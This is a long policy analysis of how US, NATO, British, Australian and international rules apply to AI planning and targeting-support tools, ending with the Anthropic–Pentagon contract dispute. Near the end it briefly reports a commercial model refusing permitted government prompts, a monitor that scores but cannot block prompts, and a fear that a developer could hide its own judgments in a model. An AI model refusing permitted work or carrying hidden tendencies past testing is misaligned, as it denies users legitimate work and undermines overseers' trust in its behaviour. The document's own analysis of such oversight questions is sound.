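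Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates only if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, and courts judge a commander on the information available at the time. If a tool labels a barn an artillery position with high confidence, and officers reasonably believe it, there may be nobody to convict. The Army could still relieve the commander for poor judgment, but that would not fix the software.

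The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, apply to all AI capabilities, including planning tools. The five principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources. Reliability means that each capability has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department tests it for those uses. A tool built to criticise war plans could meet the requirement for well-defined uses, but this would be harder for a general chatbot because staff can use the same product for tasks as different as filling in travel forms and planning river crossings.

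The principles are weak on enforcement. Directive 3000.09 requires officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, that its AI is consistent with the principles, but it requires no such check for a staff tool. An officer who thought a chatbot's uses were too loosely defined could cite the principles in a complaint, but they don't specify who must approve or withdraw the tool.

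The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* set more specific rules, which lasted from October 2024 to June 2026. It regulated uses of AI, so it could apply to software not considered a weapon. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. It also barred them from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning to readers. For other high-impact uses, it required risk assessments, realistic testing and measures against over-reliance on AI.

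The framework would have covered the civilian-harm estimate in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's targeting example. It would probably not have covered the brigade's plan for the ford, though the warning rule might have applied to an intelligence summary used to make that plan. NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, rescinded the framework and set its own testing deadlines.

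### The revision due in September 2026

NSPM-11 also ordered Defense Secretary Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether the revision will mention decision support.

The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing a text. A fiscal 2024 law requires it to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the briefing need not be public. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in the summer to ask what was going into the update. He had received no answer when NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

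The order allows for a wider directive. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the yearly reviews must "account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and ensure the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. "AI systems" is a broader term than "weapon systems", so the Pentagon could comply by extending the directive to target-ranking software, but it could also comply by changing only the rules for drones and missiles. Much of the public argument is about the weapons rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. A better definition would help a drone developer but would not bring the brigade's chat software under the directive.

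### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could settle the question by statute. It would usually do so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has one section on autonomous weapons and the acquisition of AI capabilities and another on human oversight of the use of force.

Accounts of the key prohibition differ. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid using AI to plan military attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would affect much staff work. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without such judgment. The committee largely took its language from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill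 by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill's wording is narrower still, banning "the employment of lethal force by autonomous weapon systems" without human judgment.

Suppose an officer at a headquarters picks a gun position from an AI-ranked list and sends a crewed aircraft to bomb it. A ban on planning attacks without human judgment would cover this case, but the Coons-Reed wording would not, because no autonomous weapon applied the force. It is therefore less certain than NOTUS's account suggests that the Senate would require human judgment in AI-assisted planning.

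Other clauses of the Coons-Reed bill apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons. Before prototyping, the under secretary for research would have to verify that the design lets "commanders, operators, and analysts" exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Directive 3000.09 mentions only commanders and operators. Adding analysts makes sense for advisory tools because analysts are often the first to read a target list. An AI capability would also need legal review before prototyping and again before fielding.

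The bill then repeats the directive's exemption for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but oddly places it in a list of categories of autonomous weapon systems. A supplier could cite the exemption to argue that the law doesn't cover a planning tool, while a congressional committee could cite the bill's many references to AI capabilities to argue that it does. If Congress wants the law to cover staff software, it would do better to say so explicitly.

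The bill also gives "appropriate levels of human judgment" a strange definition, because the levels it sets are levels of risk. Weapons have two levels, based on the risk to life if the system fails. AI capabilities also have two, and the higher one applies if a capability uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect its designated mission. The definition doesn't specify how long an officer should look at a target, what to check or when to refuse. The test for the higher AI level also doesn't mention harm to civilians, even though preventing such harm is one of the stated purposes of the classification.

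Parts of the bill closely follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, so enacting it would turn a version of them into law. But its wording weakens some of the points that matter most for language models. It replaces "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" with deliberate steps to ensure accuracy. The corresponding clauses also omit the requirements for auditable methods and data sources and for explicit, well-defined uses. Omitting the second requirement would make the standard easier for a general chatbot to meet.

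Verification would remain valid for three years and also cover "substantially similar" variants. A weapon may change little in three years, but a headquarters that follows the Pentagon's goal of adopting new models within 30 days of release could go through dozens. The Pentagon would have to decide whether a new model in an old interface counted as a similar variant.

The committee added material from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's provision codifies the 2023 policy, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026), and is intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from the senator's office, describes its aim as "meaningful human judgment and accountability", combining the campaigners' term "meaningful" with the Pentagon's term "judgment". One bill text before the U.S. Congress applies the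 responsibility requirement to "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates. If that wording became law without the weapon-system exemption, it would be hard to argue that it didn't cover a target-ranking tool.

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's framework would require, among other things, supervision by human operators, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records could help an investigator find out why the tool had marked the barn, but they would not help with the ford, which is not a target. The committee also wants a repository of failures and near misses, which could be useful for staff software if headquarters had to report to it.

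The House approach is less detailed. Basumallik and colleagues report that its committee text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The text refers to "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, so the new policy could extend to advisory tools. These procedures would be useful after a mistake, but they would not give the responsible officer better information beforehand.

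A separate House bill comes closest to regulating the output of a targeting aid. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. For the barn, a commander could ask a scout to look. It is less clear that a drone photograph would count if software had already marked the object in it as a gun. This rule is more practical than the phrase "appropriate judgment" because it prescribes something an officer can do.

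None of this is law yet. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on moving towards debate of its version, short of the 60 votes needed, and on 22 July the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). On 15 October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists House documents but no text agreed with the Senate, and none appears to be public in early December. These annual acts have become law on average 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, so this one is late, but not unusually late. Negotiators may still change or drop the AI clauses.

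### Whether to regulate staff software like a weapon

The Pentagon tells its critics that the existing arrangement already makes people responsible. An official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This is legally correct, and critics don't propose holding software responsible instead. But making an officer responsible for using a tool does not give him or her the means to check it. The brigade commander cannot test a language model between Monday evening and Thursday morning. The officials who chose and configured the tool had more opportunity to find its faults, but they usually don't sign the order.

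The same official said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. The directive has no general rule requiring this. It defines weapons that can select and engage targets without further operator input, and sets out how the Pentagon may approve them.

Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technologies. The text supports this for weapons, because its definitions depend on what a weapon does and so would cover a drone steered by a language model as readily as one running older software. But the directive excludes non-weapon systems, so it cannot adapt to staff tools in the same way. Horowitz also trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That incentive is probably weaker for planning software, since a missile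 that misses its target on a test range has visibly failed, while a bad plan can be blamed on the enemy or the weather.

Horowitz sees an opportunity for Congress to write into law the central role of humans in decisions about force. Such a law would guard against a future commander handing the decision to a machine. It would change little in the river example, where the commander did make the decision, but with incomplete information.

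Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose more specific duties. They want the revised directive to cover decision-support systems and the Pentagon to name an accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", and it would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning.

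The argument for covering advisory software is strongest for tools that rank targets. The Pentagon already requires tests and legal review when a weapon system ranks targets for its operator, and moving that function to another computer does not seem to remove the need for either. A separate tool may need them more, because it can send bad targets to many weapons. Logs of the documents retrieved and the changes made to them would be better evidence than the proposed record of reasoning, because language models can fabricate justifications.

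The proposal also has a gap, because most of its duties apply only when there is a target or a recommendation to use lethal force. They would cover the four guns but not the choice of ford, even though that choice led to the question about the guns. Adding decision support to the directive would not fully solve the problem if the directive still defined failure as an unintended engagement, because a test for such engagements might miss a tool that led the commander to intend the wrong thing.

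The phrase "means or method of warfare" comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, so its reviews rest on Pentagon policy, which refers to weapons and weapon systems. The Pentagon could still choose to adopt the wider phrase. A tool that determines which objects an analyst sees first, and how certain they look, arguably changes a force's method of attack, whereas a tool that allocates trucks does so only in a very loose sense.

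There are good reasons not to require weapons reviews for all staff software. Maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets have long influenced where bombs fall, and nobody reviews them as weapons. Legal reviewers ask questions such as whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering. Those questions have no clear answer for a program that writes text, because the legality of a strike it recommends depends on the target and the circumstances. The model and its library may also change every month, and reviewing every change could delay useful corrections or make the review a formality.

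These objections work well against a rule for every tool in a headquarters, but they are weaker against a rule for software that recommends targets, a narrower group more directly connected to an attack. Reviewers could ask whether the tool shows its sources, whether its estimates of civilian harm are accurate enough to use, and which kinds of target the Pentagon has tested it for. Minor updates could go through a standard set of tests, with a full review if the results changed.

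The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes compliance with the law of war, treats autonomous weapons and decision-support tools differently. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on the rest. It has not called for a ban on decision-support tools, and accepts that better information could help commanders protect civilians. It holds that the tools should support the human judgments the law requires and must not replace them, and that people need enough time and information to make those judgments. This standard is more useful to a staff than one that only requires a human to be present, though each army still has to work out how much time and information is enough.

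DiNapoli would drop the test of whether a human is in the loop. Staff software is a good case for dropping it, since this software has a human in the loop by definition and always passes. The test is still useful for weapons, where it separates systems that wait for an order from those that do not. For decision support, an inspector would learn more by asking what the officer saw, which sources were available, how long the review took and whether anyone rejected a recommendation.

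A rule that applied to uses would also suit products that combine planning and targeting. The rescinded 2024 framework worked partly in this way. In the brigade's chat window, stricter duties could begin when the tool first returned a position to strike. The tool would then keep fuller records, and a named officer would have to confirm each position from another source. But an officer who asks only how to keep the crossing safe may receive a list of guns. The software would have to detect from its own answer that it had moved from planning to targeting, and someone would have to test how often it missed this.

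## What NATO and allied rules require

NATO's rules on AI cover planning tools whether or not they count as weapons. In October 2021, as part of its first AI strategy, NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use that "apply across all types of AI applications". They would cover the brigade's chat software both when it summarises an order and when it ranks guns. But each principle is only a sentence or two long, and NATO leaves its members to decide what tests, records and named officials most of them require.

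### The six principles applied to a planning tool

Lawfulness means compliance with national and international law, including the law of war. A headquarters could meet this principle with a written legal opinion that lists what the staff may use the tool for, and a rule that staff must involve a military lawyer as soon as the tool's answer names a target. But NATO members don't all have the same legal obligations. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I and most of its allies have, so an opinion written for an American staff might not be enough for a multinational one.

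The principle of responsibility and accountability requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and a clearly responsible human. Using a language model does not make this principle harder to satisfy. Besides the commander who signs the order, a second officer should answer for the choice of model, the document library and the updates, and should formally accept each new model before the staff uses it.

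Explainability and traceability are much harder. NATO wants AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through its sources and review procedures. A useful log for a course-of-action tool would hold the officer's question, the passages the search returned, the model version, the answer and any changes the staff made. An investigator could then find the engineer's April report and see that the model had dropped the word "probably". The log would not show why, and the model's own explanation would be unreliable.

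Keeping one log per answer also fails to capture errors that pass through several documents, as this one did from the estimate to the commander's slide. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), panel members discussing this problem suggested that future doctrine could cover how organisations track the many smaller actions that different AI systems have informed, and how people checked them. They also warned that tools used before targeting begins can have an "invisible" but significant influence on later decisions.

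An application is reliable in NATO's sense only if it has "explicit, well-defined use cases" and is tested for those uses throughout its life. A headquarters could build a test set of old exercise problems with known traps, such as an instruction hidden in an annex, and count how often the tool's plans miss them. It would have to run each problem many times, because the tool's answers vary. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in civil public services, has a design that a military tester could borrow. It used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics, and compared the results across eight configurations and five repeat runs with nothing changed. Plans are harder to score than topic labels, because a plan for a river crossing has no single correct answer.

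Once the supplier replaces the model, the existing test results describe software that the staff no longer uses. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists repeatable behaviour and up-to-date test evidence among the assumptions that may not hold for agents. NATO's principle requires testing across the whole life cycle, so a headquarters that tested only the first version would not comply. But the principle doesn't specify how large a change requires new tests.

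NATO's principle of governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An officer can close an advisory tool at any time, but removing its influence is harder. The headquarters needs someone with the authority to suspend the tool for all staff, a list of the documents it contributed to, and staff who can plan without it. NATO also asks for the ability to detect unintended consequences, which is difficult here because a bad plan can be as well presented as a good one.

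The last principle, bias mitigation, requires proactive steps against unintended bias. NATO mentions traits such as gender and ethnicity, which matter when a tool helps judge who may be a threat. A course-of-action generator may also favour manoeuvres that are common in its training text, or whatever the planner seems to prefer. Testers can look for both tendencies by changing details that should not affect the recommendation, such as the order of the options or the tone of the question, and checking whether it changes.

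### How far the principles bind

NATO revised its 2021 AI strategy on 10 July 2024 and named generative AI, which includes language models, as a new priority. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that day that the alliance had released only a summary with few details. In the summary, NATO kept the six principles unchanged. It distinguished narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from multi-purpose frontier models, and called it vital to use the new technologies as soon as possible where they apply. It also promised more assessment templates and review processes, and the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using test centres linked to its innovation programme. These additions would help a headquarters show that it follows the principles, but they do not define the standard a language model must meet. NATO presents the 2021 and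 2024 strategies together as its current AI policy.

The Data and AI Review Board, to which each member country nominates one person, is meant to put the principles into practice. Its authority differs between NATO's own organisation and members' armed forces. Inside NATO, people in charge of AI projects periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and NATO bodies are to comply with a certification standard "once issued". National forces may choose to use the board's toolkits. NATO says the board must also avoid creating unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

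Work on the certification standard began in February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. In November 2024 Britain's defence ministry still described the board as developing it. NATO plans it as a process standard, so a certificate would show that a team had followed good practices in building and managing its software, but not that the software produced good plans. A Pentagon official told a conference that the United States had also helped NATO adapt its responsible AI toolkit, but he told Breaking Defense that the NATO version is not public.

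Allied Command Operations is part of NATO itself, so its purchase of Maven came directly under the principles and under a separate commitment in the 2021 strategy to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. A British or Polish brigade under the same command would bring its own national tools and rules. Officers from several countries could therefore work on one plan with software that different governments had tested to different standards, or had not tested for planning at all.

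### Britain's directive on dependable AI

Britain has published the fullest national rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to AI projects across the ministry and the armed forces. It distinguishes what staff "must" do, which is compulsory, from what they "should" do, which is not. Its examples of software within scope include decision-support tools for developing courses of action, allocating tasks and planning logistics. JSP 936 would therefore cover Thunderforge in Britain, though Directive 3000.09 does not cover it in the United States.

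The directive exempts ordinary office software, such as Microsoft's Copilot, if the material it produces carries little risk. A British captain who asked Copilot for three ways to cross a river would be using an exempt product for a purpose the directive covers. The sensible reading is that the exemption ends when the risk stops being low, but nobody may notice when that happens, because no project team is watching what the captain types. The directive still makes the captain responsible for checking the output, even when the software is exempt.

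Several of the rules fit language models well. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" from generative AI may mislead people into poor decisions. Documents and images made with the help of AI must be labelled, so the slide recommending the ford would carry a notice. The commander would learn from it that a model had worked on the slide, but not which words it had changed. Where AI gives an operator "advice", the project team should also identify other sources of the same information and where they come from. That rule, which is a "should" rather than a "must", would have pointed the brigade's staff towards the engineer's report.

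#### Responsible officers

The UK Ministry of Defence requires each large organisation within it to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a ministry paper, lists 17 organisations that have done so, including the Army, the Navy and the nuclear weapons establishment. These officers set up training, procedures and ways to report problems, and every year their organisations submit a statement backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The officers do not test or certify software, or run it in operations. The senior official in charge of each project remains responsible for most of its risks.

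When a tool moves from its developers to the unit that will use it, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. These officers must also make sure that AI developed abroad meets British policy. This matters a good deal for planning software because Britain has bought from Palantir and the best-known language models are American. Suppliers that build on someone else's model must give compelling reasons why doing so hasn't weakened confidence in the product.

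#### Risk ratings

The team carries out an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and again whenever the project's scope or outputs change materially. It rates each use by how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and the rating determines who has to approve that use.

| Risk rating, with safeguards working | Approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
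| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

The ministry's AI policy unit gives special attention to AI used to apply force and to novel or contentious uses. A planning tool could fall in any row of the table. Its rating depends heavily on the "safeguards", because the team rates the risk that remains if its controls work as intended. For advisory software, the main control is usually an officer who reads the answer and can reject it. If the team assumes officers will read carefully, it will rate the risk as low and the tool will be approved locally. If tired officers accept most of what the tool suggests, that rating will have been wrong, and no senior official will have looked at it.

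Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made a similar point to the UK Ministry of Defence panel. He argued that a false output from a decision-support system causes harm only if a human accepts and acts on it, so efforts to reduce risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard it. A good assessment would therefore include evidence of how often officers catch mistakes planted in the system's output.

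#### Assurance before and during use

Before using a tool, the team must define the conditions it is meant to work in and set performance targets for them. Tests must cover normal cases, realistic extremes and whether the tool responds safely to inputs it was not designed for. For example, if the brigade asked about a river missing from the map data, a safe answer would be that the tool has no information.

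The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual output of a machine-learning system, so it relies on testing to show the overall level of risk. This is more realistic than requiring accurate explanations, which a language model cannot give, but it makes the scheme depend on the quality of the tests. The ministry's directive allows a team to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. That works for route planning, where the team can compare journey times and accidents. Few armies have measured how often their staffs produce a bad plan, so most would have no baseline for judging a course-of-action generator.

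After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones. Someone must also monitor performance at an "appropriate rate", and a subject expert should do extra checks when AI supports important or risky decisions. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must stop using it until officials have reviewed it. If an AI system is so hard to test that the risk is too great, the ministry must not adopt it.

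Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave the hardest decisions to each project. *Beyond accuracy* found the same pattern in 37 British and EU documents on checking AI, most of them relevant to civil services. The documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. This is reasonable because one error rate could not suit both a payroll assistant and a war-planning tool. However, two teams could test the same planning tool against different thresholds and both comply.

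#### What Britain has carried out so far

The directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A year after the directive's publication, the UK Ministry of Defence described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Every organisation named the shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge in its statement. The ministry also reported that it had not finished turning general policy into guidance for particular uses.

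That report is better evidence than the directive because officials had little reason to invent shortcomings. But it is still the ministry's summary of its own organisations' statements, and it does not describe how any planning tool performed in an assessment. Outsiders cannot repeat the assessments because the risk toolkit in the directive's second part is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies the ministry's AI ethics cards.

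In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook to guide developers and suppliers through the requirements, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for the duty to monitor performance and renew assurance after a change. Without such terms, a supplier could replace the model and leave the ministry to discover the change and pay for retesting. The ministry promised in the directive to review it at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. Officials were already discussing a refresh of the wider policy with the ethics panel in December 2025.

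### Australia's shorter policy

Australia is outside NATO but often fights beside its members. The Australian Department of Defence issued a policy on responsible AI in March 2026. Like NATO's principles, the policy covers AI in defence generally. The department's *Artificial intelligence* page commits the department to lawful use, values-based principles that include individual accountability, and a risk-based approach.

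An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, argues that this is the right policy but gives commanders no operational standard. In its example, an officer has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by a partner country's model and asks the legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Published Australian doctrine does not settle the question. The article predicts that, in practice, Australians will follow whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. A planning staff has more than 90 seconds, but would face the same question about a partner's course-of-action generator.

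The article proposes procedures that units could try immediately. An operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each before deciding. Units would also flag a recommendation if the model had recently changed. These procedures are meant for targeting, but the flag would suit planning too, because it takes almost no effort and staff would know when their past experience with the tool may mislead them.

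Additional Protocol I requires Australia, but not the United States, to review new means and methods of warfare as well as new weapons. The Cove's article treats it as an open question whether a decision-support system needs a fresh review each time the supplier updates or replaces its model. If it does, Australia's rule on model changes would be stricter than Britain's, at least for tools that count as means or methods of warfare.

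### International declarations

Beyond these alliances, governments have agreed to several non-binding texts on military AI that mention decision-making. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by late 2024. The declaration applies to military AI in general. It calls for well-defined uses, testing within those uses, and training that reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

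A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague the same month. Its first text, the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), names improved decision-making as one of AI's benefits and warns of unreliable systems. The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit (REAIM, 2024) lists command and control among the activities AI could transform.

The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, went furthest on staff software. Its *Pathways to Action* emphasises that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The right degree of human involvement depends on the function and the circumstances, including the training and fatigue of the people involved. The text also recommends that states limit each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails and train staff before operational use. However,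 it only invites states to "consider" risk assessments and to "encourage" clear chains of command.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| *Pathways to Action*, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

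The pre-2026 summit figures and China's support for the first text come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis by a Singapore research school. A Reuters story carried by Dawn instead reports that China stayed out of both earlier texts. Reuters counted 35 signatures on the day in A Coruña, out of 85 countries attending. The list later published as the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. Russia and Israel are not on it, nor are eight NATO members: the United States, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and the three Baltic states.

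The Netherlands and South Korea, which co-chair the summits, have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly passed resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution. The 2025 resolution called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, planned for June 2026. RSIS sees these resolutions as a way to bring the summits' ideas to more states. Every nuclear-armed state voted against a related resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained.

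Whether a country endorsed a text is weak evidence of how its army behaves, and it doesn't establish whether a headquarters keeps logs. All eight of the absent NATO members have accepted the alliance's principles, whose provisions are much like those of the A Coruña text, so their absence doesn't show that they reject audit trails or testing. The United States endorsed the texts of 2023 and 2024 and later rescinded its own detailed framework for AI in national security.

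The texts are more useful as a source of questions. A member of parliament in any of the 45 countries can ask the defence ministry which uses it has tested its planning software for, who accepted the latest model and where the audit trail is. The ministry can confirm that the documents exist without revealing their details. If it cannot, that is much better evidence of its conduct than the country's name on the list.

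## Who sets the limits on use: suppliers or governments

Even when no weapons directive covers a staff tool, its contract can limit how officers use it. Until 2026, the companies that build language models wrote many of those limits. The Pentagon now wants contracts without them, and its dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has revealed far more about such terms than the purchase announcements did.

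### Where the limits come from

The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. It describes several layers of limits that work in quite different ways.

A usage policy is a list of things customers agree not to do with a model. Anthropic has one for the general public and had a looser one for Pentagon work. By January 2026 the Pentagon policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The companies whose platforms offered Claude accepted this policy, so an officer using one of those platforms might never have read it. The software did not enforce the policy, and Anthropic could not see what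 officers typed.

A supplier can also grant exceptions. The looser Pentagon policy was in effect a standing exception to the public one, but case-by-case exceptions are harder to use in a war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had described a case-by-case arrangement in December 2025. By his account, the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time for permission to cross one of the company's red lines. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operational decisions.

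Developers train a model to decline some requests and may add filters that block others. These limits can stop an officer's request even when the contract allows it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Claude Gov could still decline a request because of its training.

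Hegseth's January 2026 strategy requires "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause overrides the supplier's usage policy and leaves only the law and the Pentagon's own rules as limits on use. It does not by itself change what a model refuses to do, because signing a contract does not alter the model's filters.

The brigade in the river example would not have broken either of Anthropic's two prohibitions, because planning a crossing is not surveillance of Americans and officers would have decided on every strike. Even the ranked list of guns would probably have been allowed, though if an officer had approved targets every few seconds, it might have been unclear whether the strikes counted as "autonomous".

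### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also awarded the company one of its prototype agreements worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

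According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed Michael the reasons over the winter. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also judged that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. These judgments were partly technical, but the company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

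Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was largely about whether a supplier could put those limits in a contract.

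Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps make it provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel production of essential goods. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since designating the company a risk implies that it endangers national security, while compelling it to provide Claude implies that it is indispensable to national security.

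Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

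Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war. The evidence in court did not support this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to a Pentagon system, the model does not change, and the company cannot access it or shut it down. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic as a supplier, because the company might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery.

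That second worry is more technically plausible, because training shapes what a model does, and a test can miss a tendency that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every developer, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own pre-deployment tests would fail to find hidden biases.

#### Two designations, two courts

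As Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeals brief, the Pentagon used two different statutes, and they led to separate cases.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |

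The California case also covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) wrote in its March ruling that, under these measures, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design a website, and a company that ran its customer-service chatbot on Claude could not have been a defence contractor. In August Judge Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Michael responded that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

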